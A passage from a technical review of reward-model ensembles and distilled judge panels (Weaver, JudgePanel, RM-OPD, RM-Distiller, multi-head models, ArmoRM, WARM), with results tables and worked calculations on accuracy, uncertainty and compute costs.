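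Stanton and colleagues tested several explanations and found that students failed to match their teachers mainly because training did not find a good solution. The students disagreed with their teachers even on the images they had trained on. One network matched its teacher on 79% of those images after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. A perfect solution existed, because the student could have had exactly the same weights as the teacher. A student started from a mixture of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random weights reached almost 100% agreement, but with 25% teacher weights it settled on a much worse solution. Student size did not explain the failure, since even students with the same design as their teachers failed to match them, and enlarging a student barely helped. More or different training data helped only a little.

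Adding varied training data therefore gives the student more information about how the teacher behaves, but also makes the teacher harder to match. Random noise and images from unrelated sources lowered every measure in these experiments. Malinin and colleagues' students, by contrast, became better at recognising unfamiliar images when they trained on images from another dataset. A developer who has critics score strange answers, to teach the student where the critics disagree, should check that the student still matches them as closely on ordinary answers.

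Reward models may be easier to copy than these classifiers. The student has to match one number instead of 100 probabilities, and it usually starts from a pretrained language model. If the critics came from the same model, the student starts much closer to them than a random network would. But a shared starting point may not be enough. Stanton and colleagues also started students from their teachers' initial weights, and those students agreed with their teachers no more than other students did.

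### Weaver: 33 verifiers in one small model

Weaver, the system described in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, replaces more models with a smaller student than any other example here. Llama 3.3 70B writes 100 answers to each question, and 33 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters check every answer. Some of these are reward models, and the others are language models prompted to act as judges.

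When each verifier picks the answer it scores highest, the best verifier is right up to 37.5 percentage points more often than the worst. Weights learned from a large set of correct answers beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points, but developers rarely have that many. Weaver instead uses *weak supervision*, a family of statistical methods that estimate each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree with each other.

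A simplified case shows how this can work. Suppose half the answers are correct, each verifier is as reliable on correct answers as on incorrect ones, and the verifiers make their mistakes independently. If verifiers *i* and *j* have accuracies *aᵢ* and *aⱼ*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which can be rearranged as

$$2\times\text{agreement}_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)$$

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2*a* − 1)² = 0.64, so verifier A is right 90% of the time, assuming it is better than chance. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 60% for C. If A accepts an answer that B and C reject, the odds that the answer is correct are 9 × 1/4 × 2/3 = 1.5, a probability of 60%, so A's verdict outweighs the other two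 combined.

Weaver first converts every score to a yes or no and drops the least useful verifiers. It then estimates how often each remaining verifier accepts correct answers and how often it accepts incorrect ones, fitting all pairs of verifiers together. It needs known answers for only about 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate how many answers are correct overall. The method still assumes that verifiers make mistakes independently, which the judges in Kohli's study and others clearly didn't. Two verifiers that make the same mistakes agree often, so the method overestimates their accuracy.

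The combined verdicts were still much better than the alternatives. The table shows how often each method reached a correct answer on four sets of mathematics and exam questions.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Take the most common answer | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
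| Average ten leading reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Always choose a correct answer if there is one | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

Not every task needed all the verifiers. On MATH500, the best single reward model picked a correct answer 94.4% of the time, slightly more often than Weaver. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best one did so only 58.4% of the time. A developer would also need to know the correct answers to some questions to find out which reward model was best.

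The student is ModernBERT-Large, a language model with 396 million parameters that reads text but doesn't generate it. The researchers trained it to predict Weaver's probabilities on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%.

The paper reports that the student keeps 98.7% of Weaver's performance in some places and 98.2% in others. It describes both figures sometimes as a share of Weaver's accuracy or performance and sometimes as a share of its *gain* in accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, keeping 98.2% of the accuracy would mean a score of 70.8%, while keeping 98.2% of the gain over the most common answer would mean 71.7%. The student beat the most common answer by 23.2 points, so it scored about 70.6% if the test questions were as hard as the rest. The figure therefore looks like a share of accuracy, and the student kept about 94% of the gain.

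The test is too small to justify these decimals. A fifth of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is about 40, so each question is worth about 2.5 points, which is more than the gap between the student and Weaver.

The savings in compute need a similar correction. The paper reports a saving of 99.97%, but its totals for 100 answers, 35.35 exaFLOPs with all the verifiers and 1.01 with the student, give a saving of only 97%. (An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations.) The 1.01 exaFLOPs must include writing the answers, because the student alone would have to read about 13 million tokens per answer to use that much. The paper also estimates that the student adds 0.57% to the compute used to write the answers, which supports this reading because the student is 0.57% of the size of the model that writes them.

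| Part of the work, per 100 answers | Approximate exaFLOPs |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 writes the answers | 1.00 |
| 33 verifiers check them | 34 |
| The student checks them | 0.006 |

The student therefore cuts the computation used for checking by more than 99.9%, and the total by about 97%. Almost all of the remaining computation goes to writing 100 answers.

The researchers call the student a task-specific verifier and tested it on questions from the same benchmark it had trained on. A student trained on science questions might do much worse on legal ones. The verifiers also had to score four-fifths of the data before the student could score the rest, and the remaining fifth contained too few answers for distillation to break even.

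### JudgePanel: one model writes the whole discussion

Weaver's student learns to give each answer one number. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a 14-billion-parameter model to reproduce the panel's written discussion. Each original panel member compares two answers and gives a verdict with a confidence rating. If the members disagree, they review each other's arguments and may revise their verdicts. If they still disagree, a final judge decides based on the full discussion.

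In one example, the question is how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if five shirts take four hours. Both answers say 16 hours. One panel member prefers the clearer answer, and another rates the two equally good. The third points out that the shirts dry at the same time, so both answers are wrong and the correct one is four hours. The final judge agrees and declares a tie. A student trained only on the verdict would get the label "tie" without the reason for it.

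The researchers ran the panel on 20,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. They kept only the roughly 8,500 discussions in which the panel's verdict matched the human one, so more than half of the panel's verdicts were never shown to the student. After learning to imitate the remaining discussions, the student went through reinforcement learning, which again rewarded verdicts that matched the known label. It earned partial credit if its final verdict was wrong but a majority of its simulated panel members had been right earlier. Most of this training aims to make the student's verdicts correct, and only the imitation stage aims to make the student match the panel.

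Qian and colleagues compared the student with the panel on two benchmarks. On RewardBench, the panel was right on 94.5% of pairs and the student on 91.3%. The student's base model scored 86.2%, so training closed about 60% of the gap to the panel. Starting from a model with 32 billion parameters raised the student's score only to 92.2%. On PPE, a set of human preferences in many languages, the panel scored 46.3% and the student 45.6%. Scores can fall below 50% because a judge can also declare a tie.

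By the formula above, the panel and the 14-billion-parameter student must agree on between 85.9% and 96.8% of RewardBench pairs. The student's verdicts also depend partly on the order of the answers. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons on which it scored 74.5%, the student did not choose the same answer in both orders for 17.4% of pairs. It must disagree with any judge that ignores order on at least one of the two verdicts for each of these pairs, which is at least 8.7% of all verdicts across both orders.

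The most useful result for distillation is a comparison of training data. The researchers trained the same model on increasingly detailed versions of the judgements:

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 72.3% |
| Verdicts only | 87.8% | 76.3% |
| One judge's reasoning | 88.1% | 77.6% |
| Independent judgements and a majority vote | 88.5% | 78.6% |
| Full discussions | 89.5% | 83.8% |
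| Full discussions, then reinforcement learning | 91.3% | 87.5% |

On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small differences in content, students trained on the panel's full discussions scored 7.5 points higher than those trained on verdicts alone and 5.2 points higher than those trained on independent judgements. A student can evidently learn information from the panel's arguments that its verdicts don't contain.

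The student is slow for its size because it writes out the whole discussion each time. It has 14 billion parameters compared with the panel's 260 billion, which saves a lot of memory and computation, but it still took 1.5 minutes to judge 100 pairs, about half the panel's 2.9. Think-J, a judge with 32 billion parameters that writes ordinary reasoning, took 1.0 minute and scored 90.5% on RewardBench.

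In principle, disagreement among the simulated members could also warn a developer about doubtful cases, as it does with a real panel. When the student's members changed their votes on RewardBench, they moved to the right answer 91% of the time. That suggests the discussions help somewhat, but it doesn't establish that the simulated members disagree about the same answers as the real ones. A single network generates all of the simulated members' responses, so they may well share its mistakes. The panel members also all judge overall quality, so they are closer to a set of different models with the same task than to a panel of specialised critics.

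To adapt the student to a particular field, Qian and colleagues trained it further on 200 to 500 labelled examples that resembled each benchmark. This raised its scores to 93.3% on RewardBench and 46.7% on PPE, where the panel scored 46.3%. The panel did not use these examples, so the student's small lead on PPE comes from the extra data, not from better imitation.

### Three domain specialists in one judge

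In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained three 7-billion-parameter judges, one each on mathematics, code and safety, and distilled them into a single judge of the same size. All four models write a critique of two answers before choosing one.

Specialists trained separately were usually more accurate than one judge trained on all three domains. The specialists started from the same model. Training it on mathematics alone raised its accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs from 86.6% to 96.4%, but lowered its accuracy on safety pairs from 71.9% to 68.9%. Training on code also made it less accurate on safety.

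The distillation is *on-policy*, which means that the student learns from critiques it writes itself. For each critique, the specialist for that domain calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The training signal is

$$\ln p_{\text{specialist}}(\text{token}) - \ln p_{\text{student}}(\text{token})$$

If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the signal is +1.10 and the student becomes more likely to write it. If the specialist's probability is only 0.05, the signal is −1.39 and the student becomes less likely to write it. The student gets a signal on every token it writes, including those that follow its own mistakes, which it wouldn't get if it were trained only on the specialists' critiques.

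The table gives average accuracy over 16 test sets for two different base models.

| Judge | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.3% | 63.1% |
| One judge trained on all three domains | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| Distilled student | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| Three specialists, each in its own domain | 77.4% | 75.1% |

On average, the Qwen student kept 82% of the specialists' improvement over the base model, and the DeepSeek student did better than the specialists. The differences were larger on some individual tests. The DeepSeek student was 7.8 points more accurate than the safety specialist on one safety test, while the Qwen student was 8.7 points less accurate than the mathematics specialist on a mathematics test. The student and specialist must have given different verdicts on at least that share of each test, so similar averages don't mean that the student closely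 copied the specialists.

Su and colleagues suggest that skills from one domain helped in another. Another likely cause is that the specialists had extra instructions during distillation. These were written criteria for each domain, such as checking each step of a derivation, and the student learned from the specialists' judgements without seeing the criteria. Using the criteria raised the DeepSeek student's average on 12 of the test sets by 1.7 points, to 79.5%. The specialists averaged 79.1%, so without the criteria the student would have scored more than a point below them. The criteria also made the student's critiques about a quarter longer, at nearly 4,400 tokens on average.

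The experiment also shows that a critic can lose influence by accident if its critiques are short, just as it can if the labelling budget favours another critic. Mathematics critiques are long, so they made up 63% of the tokens the student wrote, compared with 22% for code and 15% for safety. If every token counts equally, the mathematics specialist has about four times as much influence as the safety specialist. Correcting for length raised accuracy by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, and left mathematics almost unchanged.

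This student doesn't reduce the computation per answer, because only one specialist judges each answer and the student is the same size as that specialist. The developer no longer has to keep two extra models in memory or identify the domain of each question. Since the specialists never judge the same answer, they can't disagree about it. The results show that one model can learn several kinds of judgement, but they don't show what happens to a safety objection when an accuracy critic scores the same answer highly.

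Results were mixed on tasks outside the three domains. The student was right on 61.0% of chat comparisons, a little above its base model's 59.4%. In creative writing, it scored 5.3 points higher than the judge trained on all three domains when picking the best of several pieces, but 2.8 points lower when comparing pieces in pairs.

### Distilling a single judge

Developers more often distil one language model than a panel. Constitutional AI, from 2022, is an early example, though its many written principles make it somewhat like a panel. It trains one preference model on all the comparisons. If each comparison applies only one principle, the training data are pooled votes, which don't record how serious a violation is.

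Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, studied what a student loses when it learns only from such verdicts. They used one teacher at a time, either GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B, to train a 3-billion-parameter reward model that outputs a single number, with training data from 10,000 prompts. RM-Bench shows the problem most clearly because it varies the style of the answers. The more elaborately written or formatted answer is the better one in its easy pairs and the worse one in its hard pairs.

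| Judge | Easy pairs | Normal pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, the teacher | 83.8% | 70.9% | 48.2% |
| Student trained on verdicts alone | 91.9% | 62.3% | 13.6% |
| Student with the full method | 86.4% | 64.8% | 32.2% |

The student trained on verdicts beat its teacher on the easy pairs but did far worse than chance on the hard ones. It had apparently learned to prefer elaborate answers, which usually matches the teacher's verdicts on ordinary data. On the hard pairs, it must have disagreed with GPT-4o at least 34.6% of the time. A policy trained against this student could raise its reward just by adding detail and formatting.

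Zhou and colleagues made three changes to the training, which together raised the student's average on RewardBench from 70.3% to 79.5%, compared with GPT-4o's 82.4%. To begin with, the student learned to match the difference between the teacher's two scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(\big[r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big]-\big[s(\text{chosen})-s(\text{rejected})\big]\Big)^2$$

Here *r* is the student's score and *s* is the teacher's. This target keeps the size of the gap, which a verdict leaves out, and it raised the average to 72.7%.

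In the original pairs, the two answers came from different language models and often differed in length and formatting, so the student could predict the verdict from style. The researchers next had the teacher correct the rejected answer with as few edits as possible and used the corrected version as the chosen one. For a question about the last element of a Python list, the teacher changed only `L[0]` to `L[-1]`. This left the student little to learn from except the correction, and its average rose to 76.8%. The remaining gain came from also training the student to write text like the teacher's, which helped it retain its knowledge of language.

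These changes helped most when data was scarce. With 1,000 prompts, the student trained on GPT-4o's verdicts scored 50.3% on RewardBench, no better than guessing, while the full method reached 76.1%. A developer with an expensive panel could use the same techniques to get more from each label, although asking the critics to correct answers as well as score them would cost more.

On IFBench, a test of whether judges notice that an answer has broken specific instructions, the student scored 57.9%, compared with 50.8% for its teacher, GPT-4o. The extra steps in labelling may explain the student's higher score. To label the training data, GPT-4o had to diagnose what was wrong with the rejected answer, correct it and then score the result with the diagnosis in view, so its labels were better informed than the verdicts it gave when it simply compared two answers.

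## Can one model do the work of several without being distilled from them?

Distillation requires a finished panel, because the critics supply the student's training targets. Developers can instead build a single model directly from the labels that would otherwise have trained the critics. They can put several heads on a shared backbone, so that the model returns several scores per answer. They can also train several reward models from the same starting point and average their weights into one network, which returns a single score. Either kind of model takes about as much compute to run as an ordinary reward model.

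### Why extra heads cost almost nothing

The backbone reads the prompt and answer once and summarises them in a list of numbers, *z*. In the simplest design, head *i* is another list of the same length, *wᵢ*, and its score is the sum of the products of matching entries:

$$r_i(x,y) = w_i^{\top} z(x,y)$$

In a 7-billion-parameter model, *z* typically has 4,096 entries, so each head needs about 8,000 operations per answer. The backbone needs 1.4 × 10¹³ operations to process 1,000 tokens, so five heads increase the total by about three parts in a billion.

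The saving in storage is almost as complete. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) put ten heads on Gemma 2B, an open language model from Google. Each head has 2,048 weights, so at four bytes per weight all ten take up about 80 kilobytes. The whole model takes up 9.34 gigabytes, whereas ten separate reward models of this size would take up roughly 90 gigabytes.

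Training the heads was quick too. The researchers first trained the whole network with one head, which took 51 hours on four GPUs. They then froze the backbone and trained all ten heads in 7 hours. This second stage had half as many steps, so freezing the backbone made each step about 3.6 times as fast.

Sharing a backbone limits what the heads can disagree about. If *z* contains no information about a factual error, no head can detect that error. Banerjee and colleagues measured how much their ten heads differed on RewardBench, with scores on a scale from 1 to 20.

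| Type of question | Average variance of the preferred answer's score | Average variance of the gap between the two answers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Difficult chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If each head made independent errors on the two answers, the gap between the answers' scores would vary about twice as much as a single score. It varied less on all four types of question, and 98% less on reasoning. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from some heads scoring everything higher than others, which doesn't affect rankings. A developer who takes the minimum score needs Eisenstein and colleagues' centring term just as much for heads as for separate reward models.

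### Cheap versions of a seed ensemble

Most early multi-head reward models were seed ensembles on a shared backbone. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* compares three ways to build a three-member ensemble from a 7-billion-parameter model. The members were either full reward models, separate heads on one backbone, or separate heads with a LoRA adapter each. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

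$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 8, the adapter has about 66,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. Adapters let the members process an answer differently inside the backbone. Each member then needs its own pass through the backbone, so a LoRA ensemble saves memory but little computation.

All three ensembles beat a single reward model. In best-of-*n* sampling, up to *n* = 200, the LoRA ensemble did about as well as the three full models, and both did better than separate heads alone. After reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 (±0.12) out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and the one trained with separate heads scored 4.20 (±0.10), so the difference may be noise. The paper also lists a score of 4.16 for the full ensemble, although the researchers write that they couldn't load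 three full models during reinforcement learning. The adapters were trained only on human labels, after an earlier stage with noisier labels, so the order of the data may also have helped the LoRA ensemble.

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that one reward model with three heads could match an ensemble of three separate reward models. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy on the minimum of the three scores from each setup, and used a larger reward model's scores as the true ones. Policies trained against a single reward model overoptimised, while those trained against either ensemble did better and reached similar true scores. The multi-head model was trained for one pass through the data and each separate model for three, so the full ensemble took nine times as many passes.

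Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, gave each of five heads two outputs, a mean score and a standard deviation that expresses the head's confidence. Each training example went to one randomly chosen head. When scoring an answer, the system takes the mean from the most confident head as the *nominal* reward and mixes it with the lowest reward from any head:

$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{nominal}} + (1-\lambda)\min_i r_i$$

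If the most confident head scores an answer 0.9 and the lowest score is 0.4, setting λ to 0.6 gives a reward of 0.70. After 800 steps of training an 8-billion-parameter policy, λ values of 0.4 and 0.6 produced average benchmark accuracies 2.42% and 2.03% higher than the nominal reward alone. Many of the benchmarks are exam questions or arithmetic, so they mainly test whether training preserved the policy's abilities, not whether people preferred its answers.

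Part of this benefit may come from weakening the reward signal. In another of Yan and colleagues' experiments, the heads returned random numbers. Training on the minimum of the five damaged the policy less than training on an ordinary random reward, and a constant reward did the least damage. The minimum of five independent draws from a normal distribution has a standard deviation about a third smaller than that of a single draw, so the policy had less noise to follow. This helps when the reward model is useless, but it doesn't show that the lowest score reflects a real fault.

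### Does disagreement between heads reveal mistakes?

Disagreement is a useful warning only if it tends to be larger where the reward model is wrong. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving tested this on summaries. They trained one reward model on a large set of human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, labelled by that model, and checked whether the members disagreed most on the pairs where the ensemble's predictions were worst.

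The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. In a related experiment, an ensemble learned from 4,096 comparisons selected from a pool of about 93,000. Selecting the comparisons on which its members disagreed most worked no better than selecting at random.

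The researchers made each member by fine-tuning every layer of a separate copy of one pretrained network. Gleave and Irving suspect that starting from the same network made the members too similar, which fits Eisenstein and colleagues' later finding that varying the pretraining improves an ensemble. This similarity could be a worse problem in a multi-head model.

Ahmed and colleagues reply that the result may be specific to summarisation. Their data had more open-ended questions, where they expect a lack of knowledge to cause more of the errors. They also describe Gleave and Irving's ensemble as heads on a shared backbone, but it consisted of separately fine-tuned networks. Ahmed and colleagues' experiment shows that training on the minimum of three heads' scores can produce a better policy than training on a single score, but they didn't measure whether the heads disagreed more where they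 were wrong. Using the minimum can help a policy even if disagreement is a poor guide to individual mistakes, so both findings may be right.

How a developer uses the disagreement also matters. Banerjee and colleagues trained policies with 20 heads on a 1-billion-parameter backbone, this time fine-tuning the backbone as well. They compared the mean score, the mean minus a tenth of the variance, and a score divided by the variance:

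$$S(x,y) = \frac{\bar r(x,y) - c_x}{\sigma^2(x,y)}$$

*cₓ* is a weighted average of the scores for answers to the same prompt, so *S* is positive for answers that score above that average. For an answer one point above it, *S* is 2 when the heads' variance is 0.5 and 0.25 when the variance is 4. The table shows how often the trained policy scored lower than its starting point on a separate reward model trained on human preferences. Every policy in the table had the same limit on how far it could drift from its starting point.

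| Reward | Policy with 1.4 billion parameters | Policy with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.2% | 47.2% |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 20.3% | 46.2% |
| Centred mean divided by variance | 18.7% | 5.8% |

Subtracting a small multiple of the variance hardly changed the risk, while dividing by the variance cut the risk sharply for the larger policy. Both methods took the variance from the same kind of ensemble, so the heads' disagreement contained useful information that the subtraction barely used. These figures measure only how often a policy got worse, not how much the others improved.

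### The current comparison of methods

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of attaching an uncertainty estimate to a reward model. Two are ensembles, one made of small neural networks used as heads on a frozen backbone and the other of LoRA adapters. A third, dropout, switches off random parts of the network's final internal state and measures how much the reward changes between repeated runs.

The remaining method, a Bayesian linear head, has only one head and calculates its uncertainty from the training data. For each training pair, it records the difference between the two answers' internal states, *z*⁺ − *z*⁻. It then adds up the products of these differences in a matrix *H*, and the uncertainty about a new answer is

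$$H = \sum_{\text{pairs}} (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^{\top} + \lambda I, \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^{\top} H^{-1} z}$$

Suppose *z* has only two entries, and the training pairs differed a lot in the first and little in the second, so that *H* has 101 and 5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An answer with *z* = (1, 0) gets an uncertainty of 0.10, and one with *z* = (0, 1) gets 0.45. The method therefore gives a high uncertainty to answers that differ from the training data, but only if the backbone represents the difference.

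All four methods turn their uncertainty into an interval around each score. The comparison counts a judgement as *confident* if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. It then rewards confident correct judgements and penalises confident mistakes. If *w* is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, *CT* the share it ranks correctly with confidence, and *CF* the share it ranks wrongly with confidence, the ranking score is

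$$\frac{CT}{w + 0.2(1-w)} - \frac{CF}{(1-w) + 0.2w}$$

Two reward models that each rank 85 of 100 pairs correctly can still score differently. A model that is confident about 57 correct judgements and 3 mistakes scores 0.55. One that is confident about 80 correct judgements and 14 mistakes scores 0.47, because it is unsure about only one of its 15 mistakes.

The researchers trained on three preference datasets, using backbones with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested on RewardBench. The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

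The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of method. Methods with a frozen backbone did much better when the backbone had already been trained as a reward model. On a general-purpose language model, they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which can adapt the network's internal state to the task. Most earlier studies used general-purpose models, so they may have underestimated how well small heads on a frozen backbone can perform. But *RewardUQ* doesn't include reinforcement learning, where training can lead the policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so a good ranking score on fixed pairs may not carry over.

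### One head for each quality

The heads in these ensembles all learn to make the same judgement. A developer can instead train each head on ratings of a different quality, such as accuracy or safety, to create a panel on one backbone. In a single pass, this panel can score answer A in the running example 0.9 for accuracy, 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.0 for safety. The developer can choose or change the aggregation rule afterwards. The ratings can come from people or from a language model. If they come from specialised critics, the training becomes a form of distillation, as with Hydra's heads.

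These scores don't measure knowledge uncertainty, but a developer could estimate it by training several heads per quality. Five heads for each of ten qualities, at 4,096 weights each, would have about 205,000 weights in total, a negligible part of the model.

ArmoRM, an open reward model released in 2024, has 19 heads on an 8-billion-parameter backbone. The heads predict ratings of qualities such as correctness, honesty, safety and verbosity. A small *gating network* reads the backbone's internal state for the prompt and gives each head a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to one:

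$$r(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i(x,y), \qquad g_i(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_i g_i(x) = 1$$

ArmoRM's heads were fitted to the ratings with the backbone frozen. The gating network was then trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with the heads left unchanged.

The gating network gives safety more weight for some prompts than for others. Suppose a user asks about a dangerous chemical, and the gate gives accuracy and helpfulness a weight of 0.2 each and safety 0.6. Answer A then scores 0.36, and answer B, with 0.6 for every quality, scores 0.60. If the prompt looks harmless, the weights might be 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. Answer A then scores 0.81 and ranks above B.

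That second case is a problem if A is dangerous even though the prompt looked harmless. The gate doesn't take the answer as input, so it can't raise the weight on safety for a dangerous one. Because the model still returns the individual scores, a developer can add a separate rule that rejects any answer with a safety score below some threshold.

The gate also reintroduces a problem with pooled preferences. It learns its weights from preference pairs, and if few of these depend on safety, training does little to increase the weight on the safety head. Unlike with a student trained on pooled votes, however, a developer can inspect the weights for any prompt and override them.

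Separate heads don't guarantee independent scores. Raters often score long answers higher on several qualities at once, and heads trained on those ratings learn the same bias. ArmoRM corrects for this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores. It chooses the multiple for each head so that the adjusted scores no longer correlate with verbosity on a reference set of answers. This correction works on average, but it can penalise a long answer whose length is justified.

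### When heads interfere with each other

With a frozen backbone, each head can learn its own quality without affecting the others, but it can use only what the backbone already represents. If the developer trains the backbone too, every head's loss changes the same weights, so an update that helps one head may harm another.

The effect of one training step shows how. Suppose *g*₁ is the gradient of the safety head's loss with respect to the backbone's weights and *g*₂ is the gradient of the accuracy head's loss. If the accuracy loss has weight *a* and the step size is η, the safety loss changes by approximately

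$$-\eta\, g_1^{\top}(g_1 + a\,g_2) = -\eta\left(\lVert g_1\rVert^2 + a\,g_1^{\top}g_2\right)$$

If ‖*g*₁‖² = 1 and *g*₁ᵀ*g*₂ = −0.5, the two losses' gradients on the backbone partly oppose each other. With *a* = 1, the safety loss falls half as fast as it would alone, and with *a* = 4 it rises. The accuracy loss could have such a large weight just because its ratings use a wider scale or because far more answers have accuracy ratings. A developer who adds up the heads' losses therefore needs to check each head separately, because the total can fall while one head gets worse.

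Judging skills can interfere with one another. For example, Su and colleagues' judge became worse at judging safety after training on mathematics. That judge had no separate heads, so the size of the effect may differ in a multi-head reward model.

Several designs lie between freezing the backbone and sharing all of it. A developer can freeze a backbone that has already been trained as a reward model, which worked well in *RewardUQ*, or give each quality its own LoRA adapter. Adapters keep the training for each quality separate, but the model then has to process each answer once per quality. With five qualities, this loses most of the computational savings of a shared backbone.

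### Averaging the weights of several reward models

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, combined reward models before using them. They fine-tuned *M* reward models with weights φ₁, …, φ_M and averaged each weight across the models:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

Averaging the weights of two arbitrary networks usually produces a network that works badly, even if both originals work well. For example, suppose a tiny network scores an answer from its number of correct steps, *a*, and its number of errors, *b*. Its first internal unit computes *a*, its second computes *b*, and the output is the first minus the second. In another network, the two units are swapped and the output is the second minus the first. Both networks score every answer *a* − *b*. But after averaging, each unit computes (*a* + *b*)/2 and both output weights are zero, so every answer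 scores zero.

Networks trained from scratch can arrange their internal units in different orders like this. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network usually keep its arrangement, and their weights stay close enough together to average. A network with small weight changes δᵢ from a common starting point φ₀ scores an answer approximately as

$$r(\phi_0 + \delta_i) \approx r(\phi_0) + \nabla r(\phi_0)^{\top}\delta_i$$

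This expression is linear in δᵢ, so averaging the changes gives the same score as averaging the models' scores. The approximation gets worse as the models move further from their starting point.

Ramé and colleagues therefore needed models that were similar enough to average but different enough for the averaging to cancel errors. All the models shared the same pretraining and started with the same head, which the researchers had trained in advance with the rest of the network frozen. They then varied the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout rate between models. They also started some models from different points along a single earlier fine-tuning run, which made them more varied.

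### What weight averaging gained

The tests used summaries of Reddit posts, with a large language model's preferences as the training labels. On summaries written by policies that weren't represented in the reward models' training data, a model made by averaging two models' weights was at least as accurate as expected from their individual accuracies, and about as accurate as averaging their scores. The gains were small, with all the plotted accuracies between about 75.8% and 76.5%.

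When Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, averaging weights reproduced fewer of the flipped labels than averaging scores did, and it was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries. They explain this with a simplified model in which each network either learns a given cue or doesn't. A cue affects the score only if the backbone detects it and the head gives it weight.

Suppose one of five models learns an accidental cue that fits some wrong labels. Averaging the five scores leaves the cue with a fifth of its influence. Averaging the weights reduces both the backbone's response to the cue and the head's weight on it to a fifth, so the cue keeps a twenty-fifth of its influence. A cue that all five models learned keeps its full influence either way. In general, if each model learns a cue with probability *p*, averaging many models' scores leaves the cue with a fraction *p* of its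 influence, while averaging their weights leaves it with *p*².

Weight averaging affected reinforcement learning much more than it affected accuracy. With six averaged models and clean labels, the best policy won 99.8% of comparisons against its starting point and 79.4% against a policy trained with the most accurate single reward model. The language model that had labelled the training data also judged these comparisons, so the win rates reflect that model's preferences rather than people's. Policies trained with averaged weights also scored higher on a separate, larger reward model and took longer to start overoptimising.

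Averaging the weights of ten models delayed the decline further but didn't improve the best policy, perhaps because the last four models were individually less accurate. To save computation, Ramé and colleagues averaged the scores of only two models, which did worse than averaging the weights of two. Their experiments don't show how averaging the weights of six models would compare with averaging their scores.

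The running costs are easier to compare. The table assumes five members built on a 7-billion-parameter network, at two bytes per parameter.

| Design | Memory | Passes per answer | Scores returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate reward models | 70 GB | 5 | 5 |
| Five LoRA adapters with heads | slightly over 14 GB | 5 | 5 |
| Five heads on one backbone | 14 GB | 1 | 5 |
| Average of five models' weights | 14 GB | 1 | 1 |

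Weight averaging does not reduce the amount of training, because the developer still has to fine-tune all five models. But the runs are independent, so the developer can do them at the same time on different machines.

### Weight averaging on a panel

A weight-averaged reward model gives each answer only one score, so the developer can't take the minimum of several scores or penalise their variance. The averaged weights also don't show how far apart the original models were on a particular answer. A developer who keeps the original models can still run them on a sample of the policy's answers to check for growing disagreement, but this takes five times as much compute for each sampled answer.

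Models with different pretraining can't be averaged in this way, so the method also excludes the most useful source of variety in Eisenstein and colleagues' seed ensembles. It doesn't remove biases that all the members share, either. Ramé and colleagues note that if every reward model favours long summaries, their average probably will too.

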